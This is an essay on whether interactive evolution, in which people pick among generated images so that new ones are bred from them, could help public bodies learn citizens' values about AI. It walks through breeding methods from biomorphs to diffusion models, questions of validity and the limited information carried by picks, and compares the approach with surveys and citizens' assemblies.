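# Breeding Images to Consult the Public on AI Futures

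## What would it mean to consult the public by breeding images?

Interactive evolution is a kind of computer search in which a person, instead of a formula, selects the candidates that produce the next set. Image breeding is interactive evolution with pictures. The computer shows several images, a person picks some, and the computer blends and alters those to make new ones. The method suits tasks where performance is hard to measure but a human can judge it (Takagi, 2018, *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*). Artists and designers have used it for decades to find pictures, sounds and shapes they could recognise but not specify. A public body, such as a city council or a ministry, might instead use it to learn what people value about the future of artificial intelligence (AI).

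### One imagined session

Suppose a city is preparing a policy on AI in public services. A resident sits down at a tablet in the library, and an official gives her one instruction, which is to make a picture of a future with AI that she would want to live in. The screen shows nine images, including a street with delivery robots, a clinic, a field under drones, a school hall and a tower with nobody near it. She taps two. An image generator, a trained model that turns a list of numbers, a text or both into a picture, then makes nine offspring that mix features of her two picks with some random changes.

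She picks two again and goes on for ten rounds. Each round consists of showing a set, picking from it and making the next. She keeps one image from the last set, which shows a narrow street in the evening, a long table, eight or nine people eating, and no machine in sight. She types the title "Home by five".

By then she has looked at 99 images. The city has the final image, the title, which serves as a caption, and a record of her picks, including the seven images she passed over in every round. A person can pick two images out of nine in 36 ways, so ten rounds and a final choice allow 36¹⁰ × 9 different histories, or about 33 quadrillion. Two residents who pick differently in the first round see different images from then on, so the city cannot compare their records side by side as it could with two questionnaires.

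The technology for this is ordinary. *Evolutionary Retrofitting* (2024) describes experiments in which users clicked the images they preferred in one batch and the generator used the clicks to make the next. After users clicked on red hair, the second batch showed mostly red hair, and the paper reports that fifteen judged images were enough for a meaningful effect. Hair colour is an easy target because anyone can check it by looking, which isn't possible with a value. *Crea.visions* (Rafner, Zana and colleagues, 2023) describes the nearest real case to the session in the library, a platform of the same name where citizens blended images of the future and the organisers kept logs, titles and captions.

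### Consultation and elicitation

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member states on policy, describes public consultation as a two-way exchange in which the authority defines the issue beforehand, gives people the relevant information, hears their views and reports back on the outcome. It separates consultation from information, where the government only tells citizens things, and from engagement, where citizens get the means to collaborate in every phase of a policy.

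By that standard, the session in the library is not yet a consultation, because the resident learned nothing about the city's plans and will hear nothing back unless somebody adds that step. It was an elicitation, which is any procedure that gets people to reveal what they prefer or value, such as an interview, a ballot or a rating scale.

*Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* reports on two "public value forums" in West Germany, which elicited lay people's values for long-term energy policy. The organisers compared the values that participants expressed informally with those from a formal model that weighs each option against several goals. The two conflicted substantially, and participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. A city that breeds images should expect something similar. If a resident's picture and her questionnaire disagree, the disagreement alone does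 not show which is closer to what she values.

### Values, tastes and forecasts

A tacit preference guides a person's choices, but the person does not or cannot state it. For example, someone may always take the café seat facing the door without ever having noticed. In *From User Centered to Participatory Design*, the design researcher Liz Sanders also counts people's dreams as tacit knowledge that can reveal latent needs, which nobody can recognise until the future arrives.

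Not every tacit preference is a value. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), most psychologists take values to be broad goals or ideals that people consider important and that carry over from one situation to another. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in politics and with friends, and adds that values serve as standards or criteria. A liking for evening light or for brick over concrete is a taste, and it doesn't help the resident judge whether a hospital should let software decide who sees a doctor first. If she avoids machines in the street, the clinic and the school, her choices may reflect a value, but they probably don't if she avoids machines only in pictures with cold blue light.

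Public values are narrower still. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman uses the term for a society's consensus on the rights and benefits citizens should have, their obligations to one another and to the state, and the principles policy should follow. Nelson (2026) applies the notion to AI in *What Do We Want From AI?*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 per cent supported principles such as freedom of speech and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. So people readily endorse such values when asked, but they disagree, as Nelson says of fairness, about what a shared value means in practice. Any unspoken public values about AI probably lie more in how people weigh familiar principles against each other than in principles nobody has yet named. Bozeman also holds that people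 arrive at a value after some deliberation, which is hard to reconcile with a quick tap on a screen.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a related distinction between what people want as consumers and the views they hold as citizens. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, which broadly agrees with his conclusions, describes his position as being that environmental decisions belong to open debate about the public interest, and that no specifiable method can determine its outcome. Someone who applied this to AI would object to the city's instruction, because a future "that you would want to live in" asks the resident what she wants for herself, whereas "a future that this city should aim for" would address her as a citizen. The city can easily change the wording, but it is harder to answer the objection that a person picking images alone is not debating with anybody.

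A forecast is a belief about what will happen, which is different from a value or a taste. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,100 people from the German population about 71 possible AI developments within ten years. Each person rated fifteen of them, including for how likely they were and how positive or negative the person found them. With zero as neutral, misuse of AI by criminals scored +67.7 per cent for likelihood and −66.1 per cent for value. Across all 71 statements, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (.054). Experts also separate the two questions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts rated AI controlling what and how we learn at +45.1 per cent for likelihood and −11.8 per cent for value, while the public rated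 it at +33.2 and −16.7.

A survey designer can ask people which future they want and then which they think is realistic, but a picture of a street with a camera on every lamp post doesn't show whether its maker wanted the cameras or only thought them realistic.

### Three claims

The proposal to consult people by breeding images rests on three claims:

1. People hold values about AI that they do not put into words.
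2. Picking images brings those values out.
3. Other people can read the result correctly enough to use it in policy.

Psychology offers some support for the idea of unspoken values. According to Shalom Schwartz's theory, which Steinert calls the most widely used in the field, people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, though they can make those values explicit by reflecting. If reflection is enough, a patient interviewer might do as well as an image generator. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that the emotionally neutral, direct questions of standard surveys are poorly suited to certain environmental values, especially ethical ones. The same may well be true of values about AI, but that is an extrapolation.

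The main reason for doubt comes from decision researchers Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), who hold in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. "Labile" means easily shifted. *Measuring Labile Values*, a review of research on the problem, warns that where people lack well-formed values, the elicitation procedure may do much to shape them, and whoever runs it can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. Image breeding looks exposed to this problem because each round shows the resident more of what she chose in the last one. After ten rounds of evening streets, she may like evening streets better than she did at the start.

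The two positions overlap, since Fischhoff and colleagues accept that the more basic values exist. The resident may have cared for years about having time with her family but formed a view on AI only while tapping. The city would need to know whether it had recorded the long-held value or the new view.

The claim that picking images brings out people's values is causal. Under the strict test in *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a measuring instrument is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. For image breeding, this means that residents with different values about AI should end up with different images because their values differ. Differences caused only by a taste for gardens or glass, or by the random changes to the images, would not be enough.

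Takagi thinks a researcher may be able to work back from the finished output to a person's own scale of judgement, because the computer adjusts its output to that scale. He also thinks the method can help people who cannot draw, compose or write poems to express a mental image. But he wrote in 2018 that few had yet tried to use it in this way. Sanders told QRCA Views, a magazine for qualitative researchers, that in her own practice people who have trouble putting something into words can put it into pictures, and can then usually find the words. But her participants made collages and talked about them, while the resident in the library could only choose among the images the generator produced.

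The third claim involves a reader as well as a maker. The maker breeds an image, and a reader is anyone who later interprets it. One official looks at the table in the evening street and concludes that residents want no AI in public places. A colleague reads the title and concludes that they want AI to take over enough work for everyone to be home by five. These readings support nearly opposite policies, and the picture fits both. If officials need the title to choose between them, the city could have learned the same thing by asking an open question on a form. The image itself must have added validity, which means it must provide information that existing methods don't.

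*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) compares the strict test with a rival approach, which assesses validity separately for each interpretation and use of a result. In Hathcoat's example, a teacher who uses scores from twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing to see who has learned the course material needs only fairly simple evidence. An administrator who wants to use the same scores to place students in academic programmes needs much stronger evidence. Similarly, evidence that bred images reflect people's feelings about AI would not yet justify an official in drafting a rule from them.

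All three claims have to be true for the city to learn public values this way. If residents have no unspoken values about AI, there is nothing to find. If they have such values but pick images by colour and composition, the final images record only their taste. If their picks reflect their values but officials misread them, the city may be worse off than if it had not asked, because it will hold a false belief about what the public values. Recruiting more residents would not fix any of these problems. Even if a planner gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance that all three are true would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

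### Images that start a discussion

Even if readers often misread the images, the method could still be useful when the person who made the image is in the room. For example, an official might ask, "You don't want any machines?", and the resident might explain that the image is about getting home by five. The misreading would then have prompted an explanation that the city did not have before. On the approach Hathcoat describes, less ambitious claims need less evidence, and the claim that an image got people talking is a modest one.

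There is evidence that images made by means other than breeding can help people discuss and refine ideas. *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop in Montréal where fourteen citizens, grouped with AI specialists and urban professionals, designed public spaces. The groups typed about 440 prompts and got four images for each. The images helped participants exchange and refine ideas, even though many looked polished and out of context and the generator had trouble depicting the needs of people with reduced mobility. Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022) had participants speculate together about utopias, turn the speculations into AI images, and then reflect on the images and refine what they had imagined. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests that generated images can act as "boundary objects" in planning, which people with different expertise can all refer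 to while they negotiate.

Participants in Montréal began with words, and those in the utopia sessions began with spoken ideas, so neither case shows what picking images would add. A city that wanted only a lively discussion would have to compare bred images with cheaper props, such as a dozen photographs on a table.

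## How does picking images make new ones evolve?

Photographs on a table stay the same however long people look at them, while a bred image changes with every pick. This works because the computer stores genes for each image, which are the numbers or instructions from which it draws the image. When the resident in the library taps a picture, the computer alters the genes behind it and draws again. The full loop has five steps:

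1. The computer makes several sets of genes, either at random or by altering those of an earlier image.
2. It draws one image from each set and shows them all.
3. The person picks one or more images, which become the parents.
4. The computer copies the parents' genes. If there are several parents, it mixes their genes (crossover), and it usually makes some small random changes (mutation).
5. It draws the offspring from the new genes, shows them, and goes back to step 3 until the person stops.

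The person judges only the pictures, and the random changes happen only in the genes, so nobody has to understand the genes to breed from them. Searches that score candidates with a formula often keep 100 to 1,000 or more. The computer artist Karl Sims kept 20 to 40, partly because a person has to look at every one (Sims, 1991, *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*). People also use the loop outside art and design. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys roughly 250 papers, including work on hearing-aid fitting and the food industry.

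The programmer first chooses what the genes are and how the computer turns them into a picture, and the images a person can breed depend heavily on these choices.

### Biomorphs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the best-known early example in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program bred "biomorphs", branching line drawings whose genes are nine whole numbers. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) gives the exact drawing rule. The first eight genes fix the directions and relative lengths of eight lines. The computer draws a stem, then two branches from its tip, then two more from the tip of each branch, and so on. The ninth gene sets the number of levels, counting the stem as the first. If it is 4, the drawing has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 lines, some of which may overlap. If it mutates to 5, there are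 31. Left and right branches share the same genes, so every biomorph is symmetrical.

A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one, so any parent has at most 18 one-step mutants. The parent sits in the middle of the screen with its offspring around it. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins remembers eight offspring, corrected to fourteen in a note on the page. Bullock (2006) describes nine drawings a round. Only one drawing breeds at a time, so there is no crossover. Bullock says that over many rounds the drawings evolve to reflect the user's taste.

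They also reflect the drawing rule. Martin and colleagues limited the genes to a small range and had a computer draw all 46,118,408 combinations. Some shapes were many orders of magnitude more likely than others to appear through random mutation, and the common ones tended to be simple. In simulations with automatic selection, a common shape could take over the population even when a rarer one was fitter. Dawkins had trouble breeding an insect shape again after he had bred it once. A person can pick only from the biomorphs that appear on the screen, so if one never appears, we can't tell whether she would have liked it.

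Dawkins later raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding some for body segments and new kinds of symmetry, which let him breed flowers and butterflies. With the first version, a user who loved butterflies could not have shown that preference, however carefully she picked.

### Formulas that mate

Sims bred three-dimensional plants from 21 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number had a fixed chance of mutating, commonly 20 per cent, and a mutation added or subtracted a random amount of up to 0.4. He also let two plants mate. In the method he used most, the child took each number from either parent with equal probability, so two parents that differed in all 21 numbers could have about two million (2²¹) different children before any mutation. He usually needed between 5 and 20 rounds to get an acceptable plant.

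A fixed list of numbers can never acquire a new gene. To avoid this limit, Sims made flat images from formulas that take the position of each point and return its colour. A mutation can change a number in the formula, swap one function for another, or wrap a piece in a new function. For example, *X* might become *X* × 0.3, and the absolute value of *X* might become the cosine of *X*. Formulas can therefore grow, and five or six lines are enough for a fairly complex image.

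Two formulas can also mate, in one of two ways. The stricter method compares the parents piece by piece and picks one parent's version wherever they differ. The looser method cuts a piece out of one parent and puts it anywhere in the other. From the same two short formulas, Sims got four possible children with the first method and 61 with the second.

The computer in this system also did some of the selecting, by estimating how long each formula would take to draw and discarding the slow ones before anybody saw them. Sims noticed that users can either pick the images closest to a goal or follow whatever looks interesting. A city would want to know which its residents were doing, because they might find a picture of the future interesting without wanting to live in that future.

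Sims later let museum visitors pick by where they stood. In *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993), a supercomputer showed 16 still images on an arc of screens, with a sensor on the floor in front of each. *Galápagos* (Sims, 1997) had twelve screens, each with an animated creature. According to the visitor instructions in the DeCordova Museum's *Decordova Exhibit* (1999), when a visitor stepped on the sensor in front of a creature she liked, the other eleven faded and its mutated offspring replaced them. If people stepped on several sensors, all the chosen creatures survived and their genes mixed. Each survivor left one screen fewer for offspring, so the museum advised against more than three people choosing at once. Two other sensors brought back earlier creatures or started from scratch.

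Unger (1999), reviewing the piece for The New York Times, found that a few passes turned robot-like contraptions into something like jellyfish. Sims describes the work as a collaboration in which visitors choose the forms they like and computers simulate the genetics, growth and behaviour. He adds that visitors are not designing in the traditional sense, which is also true of the resident in the library.

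### Picbreeder

On the website Picbreeder, which ran from 2008 until around 2016, people bred images and published the ones they liked. Each image's genes were a small neural network, a web of simple calculations joined by connections of different strengths. For every point in the image, the network took the point's position and its distance from the centre and returned a hue, a saturation and a brightness. A mutation could change the strength of a connection or add new parts to the network, so the images could become more complex over time.

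The site's main novelty was branching. Its founders explain in *Picbreeder* that users could continue from an image somebody else had published. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images in seven years. One line of published images runs from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The person who published the car depended on choices by strangers who may not have been thinking of cars.

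According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the vast majority of images such networks can draw are blobs that nobody could interpret, yet Picbreeder users found thousands of interesting ones. A recognisable skull on Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that people selected for it. A convincing street from a modern image generator is much weaker evidence of selection, because the generator can draw one before anyone has picked anything.

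### Breeding inside a trained generator

Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, bred images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the first network can turn almost any suitable list of random numbers into an image that looks like its training pictures. That list is called the latent vector, and all such lists form the latent space. In latent breeding, the numbers in the vector are the genes.

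Their generator took 20 numbers, but four are enough to show what happens to them. Suppose the resident picks two parents, A and B:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Parent B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Source, by coin toss | A | B | B | A |
| Child after crossover | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Random change | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Child after mutation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

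The generator then draws the child from (0.9, 0.3, 1.1, 1.7). Each number can affect many parts of the picture, and no single one stands for "street" or "evening". But nearby vectors usually give similar pictures, and a child often combines features of its two parents.

The computer could also blend the parents by averaging them, which gives (0.2, −0.3, 0.7, 0.4). To find a vector's length, we square its numbers, add them up and take the square root. This gives about 2.1 for A, 1.5 for B and only 0.9 for the average. Generators train on random vectors that mostly have similar lengths, so an unusually short or long one may give a worse picture. Some systems therefore blend along an arc, which keeps the length close to that of the parents. Bontrager and colleagues did not blend this way, and they think this is probably why flaws built up in their images over many rounds.

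Each round showed 20 images, and users could pick as many as they liked. The picked images stayed in the set, two new random ones joined it, and crossover filled most of the remaining places. A slider set the strength of the mutations.

Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe chosen from a list of generated images and then a face of their own choosing, with at least ten rounds for each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their success at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Afterwards they saw all their selected images in random order and chose the best. On average, the best image came 79 per cent of the way through the session for faces and 56 per cent for shoes. If the favourites had fallen at random across ten rounds, the average would have been 55 per cent. The faces seemed to keep improving to the people who bred them, while many users reached their target shoe within a few rounds and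 then chose among near-copies.

The volunteers also picked in different ways. Over half collected images that each had one feature they wanted, such as a hairstyle or the shape of a face, and hoped to merge them later. A quarter picked whatever looked most like the target overall, and two people added one feature at a time. So someone may pick a face in an early round only for its chin. If the resident picks an image of a clinic because she wants the trees outside it, her record will still show a clinic.

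All sixteen had a target to compare with the result. The resident has none, so nobody can say how close her final image came. The study shows that people can steer a generator towards something they already have in view, and that this is easier for shoes than for faces. It did not test whether picking images can bring out something they had never put into words.

Joel Simon brought latent breeding to a public website in 2018 when he launched Artbreeder, then called Ganbreeder. Users crossbreed images from a shared collection, using a slider to set how much each parent contributes to the child. Other sliders, which the site calls "genes", each change one feature, such as glasses, facial hair or colour balance. They work because moving in some directions in a latent space has a recognisable effect on the image. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) gives the example of a direction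 that turns a black-and-white picture into an almost identical one in colour.

A city could build similar sliders for "more machines" or "more people", and an official could read the settings easily. But with a labelled slider, people answer a question put in words, much as they do on a survey's rating scale, and they can adjust only what the designer thought of. Sliders also don't always produce the change a user wants. One Artbreeder user had difficulty darkening the skin in a portrait to match a source image.

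### Prompts, embeddings and noise

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. It is less obvious what to breed in these models than in a GAN, because Schaerf found no single vector that determines the whole image. The starting noise mainly affects the composition, and different layers of the network handle structure, content and surface detail. When Schaerf took the point halfway between the text representations of a dog and of an astronomer riding a horse, the model produced the interior of a room.

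Researchers have tried breeding at least three different things. The most readable is the prompt itself. In *PromptEvolver* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, takes in a target image and combines two parent prompts into a child, which it sometimes also edits. The computer then makes several images from the new prompt and scores their similarity to the target. A consultation has no target, so a person's picks would have to replace the score. Officials could then read the genes as ordinary sentences, though they would have to remember that a model wrote them.

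Another option is to breed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the pieces of a prompt inside the model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a crossover that blends two prompts position by position, in random proportions. If the blend at one position is a quarter parent A and three quarters parent B, and the first numbers in their embeddings there are 0.8 and −0.4, the child's first number there is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The child can have a meaning that neither parent has while staying close to both. This could help a person reach a picture she has no words for, but the blending may also introduce an idea she never picked.

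*Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) breeds images by blending the noise used to generate them. The model, which used no prompts, removed noise in 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise after each one. All of this noise was stored as the image's genes, and the noise of two parents was blended along an arc. To make a child, the model used the blended noise in the early steps and new random noise in the rest, which acted as mutation. The more steps used the blended noise, the more alike the offspring were.

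In their trial, the user saw ten images a round and picked two. An L-shaped sofa became dominant by the seventh round, but details such as cushions varied much more, because the early steps mainly set the overall shape. An L-shaped parent sometimes had flipped or U-shaped offspring. Each new set took 40 to 50 seconds to make, which would be slow for a library visitor, though the researchers expect faster sampling methods to work too. They acted as the users themselves, so we don't yet know how well the method would work for other people.

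### When a model does the picking

A vision-language model can also take the person's place. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the parents. It chose from 15 images at a time and published one after 20 rounds. Each run had 2,000 such sessions. The researchers compared the results with the 9,758 images in the human archive and with a control run in which the computer picked at random, to show what the procedure yields without any preference. They also tried giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities.

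| Who picked | Everyday objects depicted | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Higher is better in every column. The first column measures how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 objects. With one personality, the model did much better than chance at finding recognisable things but hardly any better at finding varied ones. It often published many small variations of the same picture. A thousand personalities brought the scores near those of humans, but 10 to 20 per cent of the images were then noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. These probably inflated the score for variety of meaning. Random picks also scored well above zero, so much of what these scores measure comes from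 the networks and the loop, regardless of who does the picking.

Some personalities show how a preference can pass through the loop. When there were only ten, one was instructed to search for the dry red of terracotta clay, and it produced many nearly identical red squares. If the researchers hadn't known the instruction, they could have taken the squares as a sign that the personality liked warm colours or lacked imagination.

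A model might still be useful if it could predict what a particular person would pick. Krol and McCormack tested this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* with one professional artist, who ranked 100 abstract line drawings by making 1,500 pairwise comparisons. A vision-language model ranked the same drawings using a prompt that the artist had written. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their top fives had no drawing in common. The overlap scores imply that they shared one drawing in the top ten and about nine in the top twenty. The model seems to have been better at separating the good drawings from the many messy ones than at finding the artist's favourites, which matter most in image breeding because they become the parents.

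### How much information the picks carry

Even when a person does all the picking, she gives the computer very little information. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one image from nine gives at most log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.17, so ten such picks give at most about 32. With two picks a round and a final choice, the resident's session could give up to about 55 bits.

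The true figure is lower whenever some picks are more likely than others. If we knew she had a 50 per cent chance of picking the street with the trees, and the other eight images were equally likely, her pick would carry only 2.5 bits.

A typical latent vector has 512 numbers, so specifying only whether each one is positive or negative would take 512 bits. Ten single picks could settle at most 32 of those signs, and the resident's whole session at most 55, with no bits left to specify how large any of the numbers should be. At one pick a round, settling all the signs would take 162 rounds, and most people would tire long before then.

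The older systems needed much less information from users. Martin and colleagues examined 46 million gene combinations, or about 25.5 bits, so in principle picking one of nine drawings nine times is enough to identify any one combination. In Bontrager and colleagues' study, users could select any number of the 20 images, so ten rounds could supply up to 200 bits for a vector of only 20 numbers. The volunteers still gave themselves 2.2 out of 5 for faces. Diffusion models use far more numbers. Some start from 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4), and Kumada and colleagues stored at least 65 million random numbers for each picture of a sofa.

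Each pick moves the whole vector, so a person doesn't have to set the numbers one by one. Ten single picks can distinguish almost 3.5 billion different histories, which is about 32 bits of information. Ten survey questions with five possible answers each carry at most about 23 bits. But a survey designer knows what each answer is about, while nine pictures of the future differ in hundreds of ways at once, and a tap doesn't show which difference mattered.

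The finished picture contains far more information than the picks could have supplied. Even a small image file of 50 kilobytes holds 400,000 bits, over 7,000 times as many as the picks in the resident's session. Sims noted in 1991 that the form usually contains much more information than the genes that produce it. With a trained generator, most of the extra information comes from the pictures it learned from, and some comes from the random numbers in the starting set and the mutations.

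Most of the final image comes from the generator. In "Home by five", the resident may well have picked images for the long table and the people eating at it. The brick walls, the clothes and the shape of the windows probably just happened to be in the same images, and she might not have minded if they had been different.

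## What do surveys and discussions already show about public values on AI?

A survey answer conveys much less than a picture, but an official knows which question it answers. Pollsters have collected many such answers about AI, and citizens have discussed the subject for days at a time. Image breeding would have to add to what a city can already learn from these surveys and discussions.

### What polls have found

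In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans holding this view. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said so of promoting innovation.

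Other US polls from 2026 had similar results. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew had also surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and 79 per cent expected it to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years.

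| Question (answers in per cent) | Reported by | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI, September | Ortutay and Sanders | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |
| Pace of AI, February | Gottfried and colleagues | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Feelings about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 52 | 37 | 9 | – |
| More harm or more good | Gallup | 39 | 52 | 9 | – |
| Effect on society over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues | 40 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
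| Effect on you over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 |

For pace, the three answers are too fast, about right and too slow.

In the last two rows, people were gloomier about society than about their own lives, so it probably matters whether a city official asks the resident for a future she would want or one the city should aim for. But these answers are forecasts, so they don't show what anybody wants.

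The answers about government priorities come closer to public values, but a respondent can call human control, jobs and economic growth all very important without trading any of one for more of another. The results also apply only to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic about AI, while people in North America and Europe expect less of it.

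### The public and the people who shape AI

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, combined open questions with a forced choice. They recruited 330 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and compared them with the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI. Participants rated their fear and hope about AI from 0 to 10 and described both in writing. Hope exceeded fear by 0.8 points on average. Participants then read the views of at least five of the 100 people on the list. Finally, they imagined a future ten years away, saw ten random pairs of statements, and chose the statement in each pair that they wished "we" had spent the money on.

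The researchers ranked the 40 statements by how often each one won. Making sure that AI upholds human rights came first, followed by scientific breakthroughs and not letting AI operate without human oversight. Preventing strict regulation from slowing AI down came last.

Job loss was the most common theme in what the study's participants wrote (144 mentions), but no statement about it reached the top ten in the ranking. All 40 statements came from the 100 prominent people, so participants could rank a fear or hope of their own only if one of those people had already expressed it.

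Younger people and academics on the list were closest to the public's ranking, while older people and billionaires were further from it. Moreira and colleagues contrast the billionaires' enthusiasm for productivity with the public's fear of losing jobs. But the public also ranked making people more productive seventh out of 40, so the contrast depends partly on whether we look at the ranking or the written answers. The comparison is also loose because the researchers took the views of the 100 from magazine interviews instead of asking them the questions the public answered.

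### Four days in Lausanne

The Swiss technical university EPFL ran a survey and then held a citizens' assembly, a group chosen partly by lot to learn about an issue and make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the results of both. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in the questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days in November 2025, and the organisers chose 40 by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and politics.

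The 40 participants spent much of the first weekend hearing experts and politicians and sorting their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the second weekend they cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals, approving the exact wording on a large screen.

The survey found broad agreement on some principles. For example, 90 per cent wanted AI systems always to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The assembly asked for things the questionnaire had not mentioned: a label certifying work as human-made, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people keep meeting in person. Participants also wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. Their wish for human company is close to what the resident may have meant by "Home by five", and the 40 participants expressed it without breeding images.

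Ireland has held a narrower discussion, on AI in healthcare. A jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations based on their belief that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

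### Visions of the future from 30 countries

A consultation can also start with the life people want and consider technology later. In CIMULACT, an exercise meant to advise the EU on its research programme Horizon 2020, more than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries wrote 179 visions of desirable futures. The exercise was not specifically about AI. The reasoning behind such consultations is that people can say which needs a technology should meet without understanding how it works, and even before it exists.

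Each country held a one-day workshop for around 36 people at six tables:

1. People shared the hopes and challenges that they or their parents had had 30 to 40 years earlier, which reminded them how much can change.
2. Each person chose one or two of about 100 pictures on the table and explained which hopes, dreams or fears about the future they called up.
3. The table grouped its ideas, and a facilitator led everyone on an imaginary journey into the future.
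4. Each person wrote one or two short stories about a desirable future, saying why it mattered and to whom.
5. The table merged or selected these stories to make two shared futures.
6. Everyone in the room voted silently with sticky dots, and each table worked up one of its two futures into a final vision.

A vision shows how a group thinks work, family, health and technology might fit together and gives the group's reasons, whereas a poll gives an official separate answers to separate questions. In comparisons with expert forecasting exercises, citizens also raised topics the experts had not.

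Much of what individuals wrote did not reach the final visions. At two per table, the workshops must have produced about 360 shared futures from more than 1,000 personal stories, and half of those 360 were dropped. Something only one person at a table cared about could easily be lost before the final vision. We also can't learn much about image breeding from the pictures, since they were a standard part of every workshop and there was no comparison group without them.

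About 964 participants filled in a questionnaire at the end of the day. They were generally happy with the process and their visions, but rather sceptical that the results would influence European research. A city that collected bred images and never told residents what it did with them could expect the same scepticism.

### Voting on each other's reasons

Online deliberation reaches more people than a workshop can. On Polis, a system for gathering the views of large groups, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software identifies groups of people who vote alike. Because participants write the statements, the organiser doesn't have to foresee every opinion. Moreira and colleagues mention a project that used Polis to collect preferences about how an AI chatbot should behave.

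The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs a similar series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two societies where AI does most tasks. One guarantees everybody a job with shorter hours and better conditions, while the other guarantees everybody an income and work is no longer central. The society with guaranteed jobs was chosen by 52 per cent of people, and the one with guaranteed incomes by 39 per cent.

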